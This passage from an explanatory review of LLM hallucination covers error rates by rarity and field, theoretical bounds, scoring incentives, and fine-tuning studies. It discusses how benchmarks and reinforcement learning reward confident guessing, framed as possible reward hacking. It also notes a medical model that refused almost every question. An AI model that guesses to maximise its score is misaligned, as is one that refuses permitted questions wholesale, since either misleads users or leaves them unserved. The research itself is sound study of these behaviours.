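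A concept that is missing from the corpus could still make sense. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list, but levamisole is a real drug, and a doctor could reasonably take the phrase to mean a skin reaction to it. Some of the answers that Jung and Gonen counted as hallucinations may be sensible interpretations. They also read 64 replies in which a model had declined to answer, and found that 17% still contained false information about something related.

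Jung and Gonen then asked the same kinds of question about real concepts, both common (at least 500 appearances in Dolma) and rare (no more than 15). The rate at which models declined questions about nonexistent concepts correlated strongly with the rate for rare concepts (0.755) and much more weakly with the rate for common ones (0.322), across 64 combinations of model, question and concept type. They conclude that nonexistent concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests.

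The correlation shows that models that more often decline questions about nonexistent things also tend to decline more questions about rare ones, though a given model may decline the two at different rates. It does not measure accuracy, since an answer about a rare but real concept may be right.

Fan and colleagues used a separate set of 350 short questions to ask models about artworks by little-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations and, in the same wording, about artworks and papers they had made up. Models declined to answer more often when the item was made up, and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure.

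The researchers suspect that obscure items appear in the training text just often enough to prompt a model to guess, while made-up items usually don't appear at all. If they are right, a company that tests a model only on invented drug names could overestimate how well the model handles real but rarely prescribed drugs.

### When everyday topics do worse

The same short questions covered art, geography, history, research and science, and Fan and colleagues found no clear link between the field and how often models hallucinated. Models did no worse on science than on art. This counts against the idea that technical fields are harder in themselves, but rarity could still have an effect, because the researchers chose questions about obscure or invented things in every field.

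Real conversations present a bigger challenge to that idea. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, sampled 400 conversations that people had actually had with chatbots and read all 800 answers. They used

hallucination rate = answers containing a hallucination ÷ all answers,

which came to 251 ÷ 800, or 31.4%. The rate was 60% for maths and number problems and also 60% for questions about dates, times and calendars. It was 41% for a group of simple questions about nature, including riddles, compared with 36% for medicine and 28% for finance. Another group, which mixed philosophy, definitions and legal concepts, had no hallucinations at all.

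Some of these results come from a broad definition of hallucination. Ren and colleagues counted any answer that was incorrect, inconsistent with itself or unresponsive to the question. One of their examples is an algebra mistake in a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, which is a reasoning error rather than a factual one. Only 157 of the 251 hallucinations contradicted known facts, and even some of those involved faulty reasoning.

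The conversations date from 2023, and almost half came from Vicuna-13B, a small open model that is far weaker than anything a professional would use now. The 24 topics averaged about 17 conversations each, so their ranking is rough. The sample also left out programming and creative writing.

Even so, the study is a warning that a model can often go wrong on a common subject when the question needs calculation. Many technical questions are both obscure and mathematical, so an error count alone would not show which difficulty caused the mistakes.

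### Is it rarity, field or length?

Technical questions often call for long answers, which give a model more chances to be wrong. Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one false claim is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 5% for a single claim and 64% for 20 claims. A study that counts faulty answers would find far more hallucination in the longer ones, while a study that counts faulty claims would find no difference.

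The results on Fan and colleagues' legal questions are similar. When Claude Opus 4.5 thought for longer, the number of claims that the judge could check rose from 1,184 at the lowest setting to 1,454 at the highest. The share that failed hardly changed, from 46.2% to 44.8%, so the number of faulty claims rose from about 550 to 650. GPT-5.2 also made more claims at its highest setting than with no thinking, but the share that failed fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. Thinking and length changed together, so the benefit of extra thinking may have hidden some harm from the extra length.

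Long answers can be accurate when the subject is well documented. Fan and colleagues note that even without search, GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of only about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about widely covered topics. On their own test, GPT-5 with thinking had an average rate of 65%. The two tests use different rules, and the requirement to name a supporting source probably accounts for much of the difference. But the LongFact rate would be hard to explain if length alone made models hallucinate.

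In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates also rose from the first answer in a conversation to the third. For research questions, between 4% and 20% of the faulty references in the first answer reappeared in later ones, depending on the model. In programming, the hallucination rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower, such as how to fix one function. Building on the first answer in a long conversation may therefore be riskier than asking a series of separate questions.

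Rarity has the best support of the three explanations. It made a difference even within a single field, both among Supreme Court cases and among psychiatric disorders. When the questions were all short and obscure, there was no clear difference between fields. The differences between larger fields are real, but they could come from how much text about each field is online, how detailed the questions are or how much calculation they need. Answer length mainly affects how many errors one answer contains.

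However, rarity does not affect every model in the same way, and a model can avoid many errors by saying less. In the earlier entity experiment, GPT-5.4 recalled fewer facts about poorly documented entities, but a larger share of what it stated about them was correct.

The identity from *AA-Omniscience* shows how much this could matter. Suppose accuracy is 70% on a familiar subject and 30% on a niche one. A model that answers wrongly half the time when it doesn't have the right answer would make 15 errors per 100 familiar questions and 35 per 100 niche ones. With a hallucination rate of 4%, like that of Gemini 4 Argon, the numbers would be about 1 and 3. This assumes the model is no more likely to guess on the niche subject, but Fan and colleagues' results on obscure artworks and papers suggest that it might be.

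## Why do models guess instead of admitting ignorance?

Models guess partly because pretraining teaches them to write plausible text whether or not they have the facts. Later training could correct this, but most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so developers have little reason to correct it fully. The effect of pretraining has been proved mathematically, but only for idealised models. The argument about tests is persuasive but has less direct evidence.

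### Likely sentences can be false

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because people often write such sentences. But a model that writes whole sentences of this kind will usually be making up the meal, because pretraining rewards it for treating them as likely and it cannot learn which of the ones it hasn't seen are true.

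Kalai and Vempala's proof depends on calibration, which means that probabilities match frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. For language models, they group together claims that the model generates with roughly equal probability. The model is calibrated if, in each group, that probability matches the claims' average frequency in real text.

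Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a model gave its more likely statements too much probability overall, scaling all those probabilities down would reduce the training loss, so training would tend to make that change.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved a minimum hallucination rate for a model that writes without a prompt, under five simplifying assumptions:

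1. The training documents are independent samples from a source that never changes.
2. Each document contains at most one fact of the kind in question, and all these facts are true.
3. The facts are arbitrary, so nobody could work out an unseen one from the others. Birthdays qualify, but 572 < 120,523 does not.
4. False claims of this kind greatly outnumber true ones.
5. After training, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

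With n training documents, the following then holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible false claims) − 7 ÷ √n

The hallucination rate here is the share of all the model's outputs that contain a false claim. The once-seen share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1.

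Suppose 10,000 documents each state one fact, and 2,000 of the facts appear in only one document. The once-seen share is 20%, so a calibrated model should hallucinate in about 20% of its outputs. If false claims outnumber facts by a million to one, the guaranteed minimum is lower, at 13%, because the formula subtracts 7 percentage points for the small corpus and 0.03 points for the ratio of false claims to facts. With 100 million documents and the same once-seen share, the minimum is 19.9%.

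The total is the number of documents, not of different facts. If the other 8,000 documents in the example state 1,000 well-known facts eight times each, two-thirds of the different facts appear only once, but the expected hallucination rate is still 20%.

The once-seen share matters because it estimates how much is missing from the corpus, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the documents state a fact found nowhere else, about 20% of new documents would state a fact the model has not seen. A calibrated model assigns a total probability of about 20% to unseen claims. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

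The bound depends heavily on the assumption of equal expected frequency. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, shows that without this assumption the error term grows with the corpus until the bound guarantees nothing. In the example with 10,000 documents, the 0.03 points would become 300. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real facts may also follow mild patterns, which would break the assumptions. For example, a doctor who has never read about a particular infection can still make a sensible guess about which antibiotic would treat it.

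The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". It compares writing an answer with a simpler task, judging whether a given answer is valid, on a test where half the answers are valid and half are random errors. Apart from small corrections,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging.

If judging the test answers by the model's probabilities would misclassify 10% of them, the model must write errors at least about 20% of the time. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. One likely reason is that those examples reflect gaps in their writers' knowledge, which are a poor guide to the gaps in the model's.

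### Does the theorem fit real models and specialist facts?

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with simple models that predict each item in a film record from the item before it. Each model trained on 10,000 records giving two actors, a film, its director, its genre and the year. As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the theorem because the models also became less calibrated.

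Miao and Kearns also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. Developers routinely remove duplicates from training text, which may needlessly increase the number of facts a model sees only once. Miao and Kearns found the same positive relationship in language models fine-tuned on biographies, but they did not test the pretraining of a large commercial model.

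Many facts in specialist fields may appear only once in the training data. A measurement may appear in one table of one paper, and the details of a routine lawsuit in one court document. Adding more text from the field repeats some old facts but also introduces new ones that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once even as the dataset grows.

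Kalai and Vempala expect most paper titles to appear several times, in reference lists, online indexes and authors' CVs, so their theorem does not explain why models invent them. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The theorem better explains invented measurements and other details.

Real models also make more errors than the theorem requires. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for facts that appear several times, yet BLOOM got most questions wrong even when about ten training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. So the theorem can explain why some errors remain even with perfect training data, but a specialist should expect more errors than its minimum.

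### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Later training should teach a model to admit ignorance. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that tests work against this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, then

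expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L.

Answering pays when this is greater than 0, which means when

p > L ÷ (1 + L).

Most tests don't penalise wrong answers, so L is 0 and a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. A model that guesses 3,650 birthdays at random can expect 10 right answers and 3,640 wrong ones. Under right-or-wrong grading, it would then score 10 points more than a model that declined every question.

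Penalising wrong answers can make declining the better choice. For example, a model might be 60% sure of a drug interaction, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and answering here earns 0.2 points on average (0.6 − 0.4). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%, and answering loses 0.6 points on average (0.6 − 1.2), so the model should decline. The Omniscience Index, in which each wrong answer cancels a right one, corresponds to the 50% threshold. A hospital might want a far higher threshold for drug doses.

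In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a hallucination. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so it ranks higher by accuracy. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

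Test scores affect a model's weights only indirectly, through developers' choices of training data and methods. Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing directly. Suppose a model trained with GRPO, the method described earlier, attempts a question four times and produces one lucky right guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know". If only the right answer earns a reward, the right guess scores about +1.7, while the wrong guesses and "I don't know" each score about −0.6, so training makes all three of those responses less likely. A developer can avoid this by rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer.

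### Do models stop guessing when errors cost more?

Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how their SimpleQA answers would be scored. All four declined more questions as the stated penalty for an error rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, they all scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct. Better grading rules are therefore not enough on their own, because these models also overestimated how likely they were to be right.

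The researchers also tried a simple remedy in which each model answered twice, compared its answers and declined to respond if they differed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the prompt stated a penalty, the same remedy improved the scores.

These results show that accuracy rankings can discourage a useful remedy, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues did not experimentally separate a model's inability to recall a fact from its incentive to answer anyway. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to supply the fact in both cases, but the honest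 reply is different.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a model never chooses between answering and declining, because it only computes the next token. On this view, rewards can change the style of a model's output, but the model will always generate something. That is true, but the output can be "I don't know", and training can make that answer more likely. To give it at the right time, though, the model needs some internal signal that it lacks the fact.

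### How a familiar name might trigger a guess

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features active almost only on known entities or almost only on unknown ones. One feature was active on known names such as "Yellow Submarine", and another on unknown names such as "Turquoise Submarine".

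Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown entities, and could even make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's influence from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

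Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions, but the same features affected refusals in the chat model. Later training seems to have reused an existing signal of familiarity to influence refusals. The "unknown" feature also reduced how strongly later parts of the model attended to the name when retrieving facts about it.

This suggests how a model could get a specialist question wrong. A drug's name might appear in 50 abstracts, but its dose for children with kidney disease in only one guideline. The name might be familiar enough to prevent a refusal even though the model never learned the dose, so the model could give a dose typical of similar drugs. The same process might explain why models declined questions about made-up papers more often than questions about obscure real ones.

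This is still a hypothesis. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every entity that fell between known and unknown, so they did not test half-familiar names, and none of their four categories was a specialist field. A direct test would measure the features on names of varying obscurity. Fan and colleagues' research questions would be a good starting point, because half come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000.

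Even a model with a useful internal signal may not act on it. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found an uncertainty-related feature that differed between right and wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The model had not declined to answer any of those questions. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

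### Must a language model hallucinate?

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. The theorem allows this because the program is not calibrated. In the example with a once-seen share of 20%, a model that never hallucinated would need a miscalibration of nearly 0.2 or more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because models can decline to answer.

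Later training can make a model less calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam and that reinforcement learning made it less so. This evidence is limited because it covers one old model choosing among four answer options, whereas the theorem concerns claims a model writes freely. Poor calibration also doesn't reduce hallucination by itself. A model that became more confident in its guesses would be badly calibrated and would hallucinate more. To hallucinate less, a model has to move probability from unseen claims to facts it has learned or to "I don't know".

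Differences between models suggest that developers have a lot of control over how often their models guess. On *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5 was about as accurate as Claude 4.1 Opus but guessed much more often when it lacked the right answer. The once-seen theorem cannot explain that gap, and neither can public rankings alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same tests. The companies' training choices probably explain much of it.

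## Does training on specialist facts reduce hallucination?

Fine-tuning a model on a specialist fact can stop it getting that fact wrong, but often makes it give wrong answers about other things it used to know. Researchers have found several ways to limit this damage, though they have tested them mostly on small models and isolated facts. Medical models also tend to do worse than general ones on tests of hallucination, but much of that gap could come from their size and age.

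### Facts a model knows and facts it doesn't

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer "50 mg" when asked about a drug that never appeared in its pretraining text. Nothing in the model's weights supports that answer, so the training may encourage the model to give unsupported answers to other questions too.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on Google's PaLM 2-S. They first had to find out which facts the model already knew. They put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 more with some randomness, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

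| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but a random one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
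| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen.

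The fall was close to linear. For questions about the same kinds of relationship as the training examples, they estimated

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples).

This accounts for 86% of the variation. If half of the training examples are unknown facts, a model should score about 40.6% when it has learned only the known half, and about 36.4% once it has learned both. The scores are low partly because more than a third of the test questions were unknown to the model from the start.

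The damage is easier to see on facts the model knew well before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, it answered 95.6% of questions about these well-known facts correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

A developer could therefore stop training early or remove the unknown facts from the data. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference when training stopped at the best point, because the model had hardly learned them by then. Both remedies suit a developer who mainly wants the model to make better use of what it already knows, but not one who wants to teach it those facts. For making better use of existing knowledge, training on "maybe known" facts worked better than training on highly known ones, with overall accuracy of 43.6% against 40.5%.

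### Learning a new fact at the cost of an old one

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt this experiment to find out what causes the damage. They fine-tuned models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on a separate set of highly known facts. Most of their figures come from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, but models with 7 and 8 billion parameters behaved similarly.

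In the first pass or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-back facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. It stayed stable when the researchers left the unknown facts out, so learning those facts caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning itself.

They also tried training only some of the weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the end.

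| Weights trained | Unknown facts in training | Known facts in training | Known facts held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, with no unknown facts in training | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts but also stopped the model from learning the new ones. This could be useful to a company that wants answers in its house style and doesn't need the model to learn the facts in its examples.

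Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model gave the right one before fine-tuning. Hallucination in this sense is a kind of forgetting, although a user who gets a wrong answer can't tell whether the model forgot the right one or never knew it. Their experiment doesn't measure how often the model invents an answer about something it never knew.

Ordinary fine-tuning corrected about 95 wrong answers per 100 questions about the new facts, but added about 15 wrong answers per 100 questions about the held-back older facts. The model will therefore make more errors in total than before if users ask more than about six questions about such older facts for each question about a new one.

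### Self-distillation

To teach new facts without this loss, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises a model for drifting away from its own earlier predictions. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format. They saved a frozen copy of it as the "teacher", then continued training on known and unknown facts together with the loss

L = L_task + λ × L_distill

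L_distill = (τ² ÷ n) × Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ qⱼ).

L_task is the usual penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. In the second term, n is the number of token positions, and pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities that the teacher and the model in training give to each possible token at position j. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p ÷ q),

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "Italy" a probability of 0.9 and "Greece" 0.1. If the new model does the same, the divergence is zero. If it drifts to 0.5 for each, the divergence is about 0.37. The setting λ controls how much this counts, and the researchers set it to 1. The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the likeliest tokens. At their setting of 0.5, they are sharper than usual.

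The teacher doesn't know the new facts, so training the model to match its predictions works against learning them, but the ordinary loss was still strong enough to teach them. With self-distillation, the model learned nearly as many new facts as with standard fine-tuning (the gap was under 1.5 points), and its accuracy on the held-back facts fell only about 2 points from its peak. By the same calculation as before, total errors would rise only if users asked more than 40 questions about older facts for each question about a new one.

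Methods that restrict changes to the weights instead of the predictions helped much less. Accuracy on the held-back facts ended between 78% and 84% with LoRA adapters or penalties for changing the weights, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers that contains facts only incidentally. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by only 2.6 points, though this left it 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points with self-distillation and by 4.3 points with attention-only training. Ordinary instruction data may therefore do little damage, probably because few of the examples teach the model anything new.

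### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the lost facts. The model may learn a habit of answering whether or not it has the knowledge. It may run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations.

To separate these, they taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on known facts fell 39 points with a million name-like places, but no more than 4 points with random identifiers, whether there were a thousand facts or a million.

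Limited capacity doesn't explain this, because the model has to store a million facts whatever the places are called. A simple habit of answering doesn't explain it well either, since both versions rewarded the model for answering questions about unfamiliar places.

The researchers then made the names gradually less name-like by replacing parts of them with random characters. With 10,000 new facts in each case, the loss was 10.3 points for fully name-like place names, 7.2 and 3.8 for the two intermediate kinds, and 2.1 for random identifiers. The loss was larger for the kinds of names whose representations in the model were more similar to those of real cities before any fine-tuning.

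They explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory, in which each fact links a representation of its subject to an answer. When training adds a new fact, the score of a possible answer y to an old question changes by

learning rate × effect of the new answer on y × overlap between the two subjects.

If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for "Greece" as the location of Milan also rises slightly, because its representations of the two names overlap. One such increase does little harm, but thousands can change the answer, especially if the model only slightly favoured "Italy" before.

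The account predicts which kinds of new fact do more harm, but not how much. Its fuller form predicts that forgetting depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. Given the raw similarities the researchers measured, a million random identifiers should have done more damage than 10,000 name-like places, but they did less. Raw similarity may include features that nearly all inputs share, which would overstate the overlap that causes forgetting.

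This could be a particular problem for specialist training. A new drug often has a name similar to those of older drugs in its class, and a revised regulation may share most of its title with the version it replaces. Teaching a model a new fact might disturb the closely related facts that a specialist is most likely to ask about. Kaplan and colleagues tested this mechanism only on places and countries, so it still needs to be tested on medical or legal names.

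### Overconfidence and the timing of the damage

In the biography experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the models became overconfident about unseen people as soon as they learned about others. Fine-tuning therefore starts from a model that makes confident errors, which take many training steps to correct.

Within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on facts about new people, the model lost much of its knowledge about the original people and learned almost nothing about the new ones. Replay (mixing in biographies of the original people) did not prevent this early loss, but it helped the model recover some of the lost knowledge later.

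This timing conflicts with the results of Gekhman and colleagues, whose model lost its old facts only as it learned the new ones. If a model loses old facts before it learns new ones, stopping early won't prevent the loss. The difference may come from the models. The small model in the biography experiments had learned only about invented people, so its store of facts was probably much less robust than that of PaLM 2-S. A developer would be wise to test the model's recall of known facts from the first steps of training.

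The two lines of work agree more on where the damage occurs. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and they reproduced the main effects in a tiny network with no attention layers. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, training the feed-forward layers alone caused nearly all of the loss.

### Are some kinds of new fact more harmful?

A specialist corpus may contain whole categories of facts that are new to the model, such as one manufacturer's part numbers. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that unknown facts do more harm when they fill a whole category than when the same number are scattered among known facts.

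The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study. They first taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 2,000 of them, and kept half of these for testing. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the other people, in which all the facts of one type, such as university, were ones it had not been taught. Accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell, but by less, on the other types and on real facts from Wikidata, an open database.

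The mix of known and unknown members within a category mattered more than the overall share of new facts. Accuracy declined gradually when the researchers replaced a few known universities with unknown ones and kept the rest, but it fell steeply when they used the same few unknown universities and removed the known ones. A developer adding a new category might therefore do less harm by including some members that the model already knows.

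Dang and colleagues link the loss to attention. As the model learned unknown facts, it paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. Attention patterns stayed stable in the biography experiments, but those used different models and measurements, so the results may not conflict. Penalising changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the loss on facts of the affected type and on the real facts, which suggests that attention plays some part.

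The errors also spread through shared wording. Training on unknown facts in one reasoning task reduced performance by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Many developers generate thousands of training questions from a few templates, and varying the wording might limit the spread.

Saving some known facts for the end of training, instead of mixing them in throughout, was a simple remedy that worked well in these experiments. When these facts made up 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate on the invented people as a model trained only on known facts, and slightly more accurate on the real facts. Even 5% helped considerably. The remedy also protected types of fact that the final batch did not cover, so it does more than rehearse particular answers. The main findings also held in models with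 up to 32 billion parameters.

### Do medical models hallucinate more than general ones?

Comparisons of finished models may appear to show directly that specialist training is harmful. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the median share of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical models. The paper concludes that narrow fine-tuning can cause a model to make things up.

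The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison covered seven general and four medical models, and the test statistic implies that the general model scored higher in 27 of the 28 possible pairings. If the two groups were alike, a result that lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the models are independent, but several of the general ones came from the same companies.

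But the design cannot show that medical training caused the gap. The general group included OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all large commercial models. The medical group included PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca-13B, both built on Meta's early LLaMA models, and Google's newer MedGemma. The study did not compare any medical model with its own base model, which for MedGemma is the general model Gemma 3 (Sellergren, Steiner and colleagues, 2025, *MedGemma Technical Report*).

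The questions, from a test called Med-HALT, also favour skills other than medical knowledge. Some ask for a paper's title, given only its number in the PubMed database. Others are nonsensical or offer no correct option. Physicians who examined the remaining errors traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge. More medical facts would not fix those errors, whereas the general group included models trained specifically to reason.

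Age alone might account for a gap of this size. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) compares four models of similar size on about 21,000 medical questions each. The hallucination rate is the share of questions whose answers the study labels as hallucinations.

| Model | Base model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B (medical) | LLaMA | 57.3% |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | Llama 2 | 55.7% |
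| BioMistral-7B (medical) | Mistral | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | Llama 3.1 | 20.8% |

The rates fall with each newer base model, and the general model leads by 24 to 37 points without being much larger. It is the only one of the four with "Instruct" in its name, so instruction training may explain part of its lead. The rates also depend heavily on the questions. All four models had rates below 8% on one set of machine-made questions based on PubMed papers.

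Model size also matters. According to heise online's *Medical False Statements*, a news report on another study, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of false medical statements. The small general model Gemma-3-4b-it accepted more than 60%, so a lack of medical training does not protect a model. The medical model MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that larger models often did better than smaller ones in its tests of MedGemma.

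*MedVH*, a test of models that answer questions about medical images, provides better evidence of harm. The medical models hallucinated more than the general ones even though they did better on standard medical tasks, so general weakness cannot easily explain the result. Fine-tuning on small datasets may have taught them to produce a medical answer whether or not the image supported one. Confirming that would require comparing each medical model with the general model it was fine-tuned from.

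### From isolated facts to a field's literature

Most of the fine-tuning experiments teach a model thousands of unconnected facts, each as a short question with a short answer. A medical textbook, by contrast, explains why a drug is dangerous for patients with kidney disease, mentions it again in other chapters and connects it to facts the model may already know. These connections might make new facts easier to learn and less disruptive. But they also increase the overlap with old facts, which should do more harm if the interference account is right.

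Experiments with real specialist material are often too small to settle whether training on specialist facts reduces hallucination. Porwal, S and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on documentation for a software library, using only 1,260 questions and answers. On test questions that closely resembled the training ones, 18% of the model's answers were wrong. Another 38% were right but contained extra details, and its answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers. But the researchers did not report how the original model answered the same test questions, so it could have made the same errors before fine-tuning.

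A step Dang and colleagues took before their main experiment suggests a more promising way to teach a field's facts. They familiarised the model with the 1,000 invented people in their "known" training set through continued pretraining on 50 differently worded versions of each biography. Fine-tuning on questions about those people then did none of the damage that unknown people caused. A developer could likewise teach a specialist field's facts through varied text before training the model to answer questions about them. However, the fine-tuning results start after the continued pretraining, so they do not measure how much older knowledge the model lost during it.

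## How much does access to specialist sources help?

Giving a model the right document usually improves its answers about rare facts far more than ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts. Web search also removes most wrong references, but it is less effective at making a model report its sources accurately. It is unclear whether specialised legal tools beat general models with search, and two medical studies from 2026 contradict each other on this question.

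### How retrieval works and where it goes wrong

The usual way to give a model access to specialist sources is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A developer first builds an index by converting the documents to plain text, cutting the text into passages and representing the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (2026), Sagor, Haghighi and colleagues indexed more than 250 research articles on industrial 3D printing, along with technical standards, process guidelines and material datasheets.

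Technical documents are easy to damage at this stage. Software that reads scanned pages can garble a number, and splitting the text into passages can separate a table row from its heading. In a guideline for the imaginary weight-loss surgery clinic, a list of blood tests could end up in a different passage from the name of the operation it applies to.

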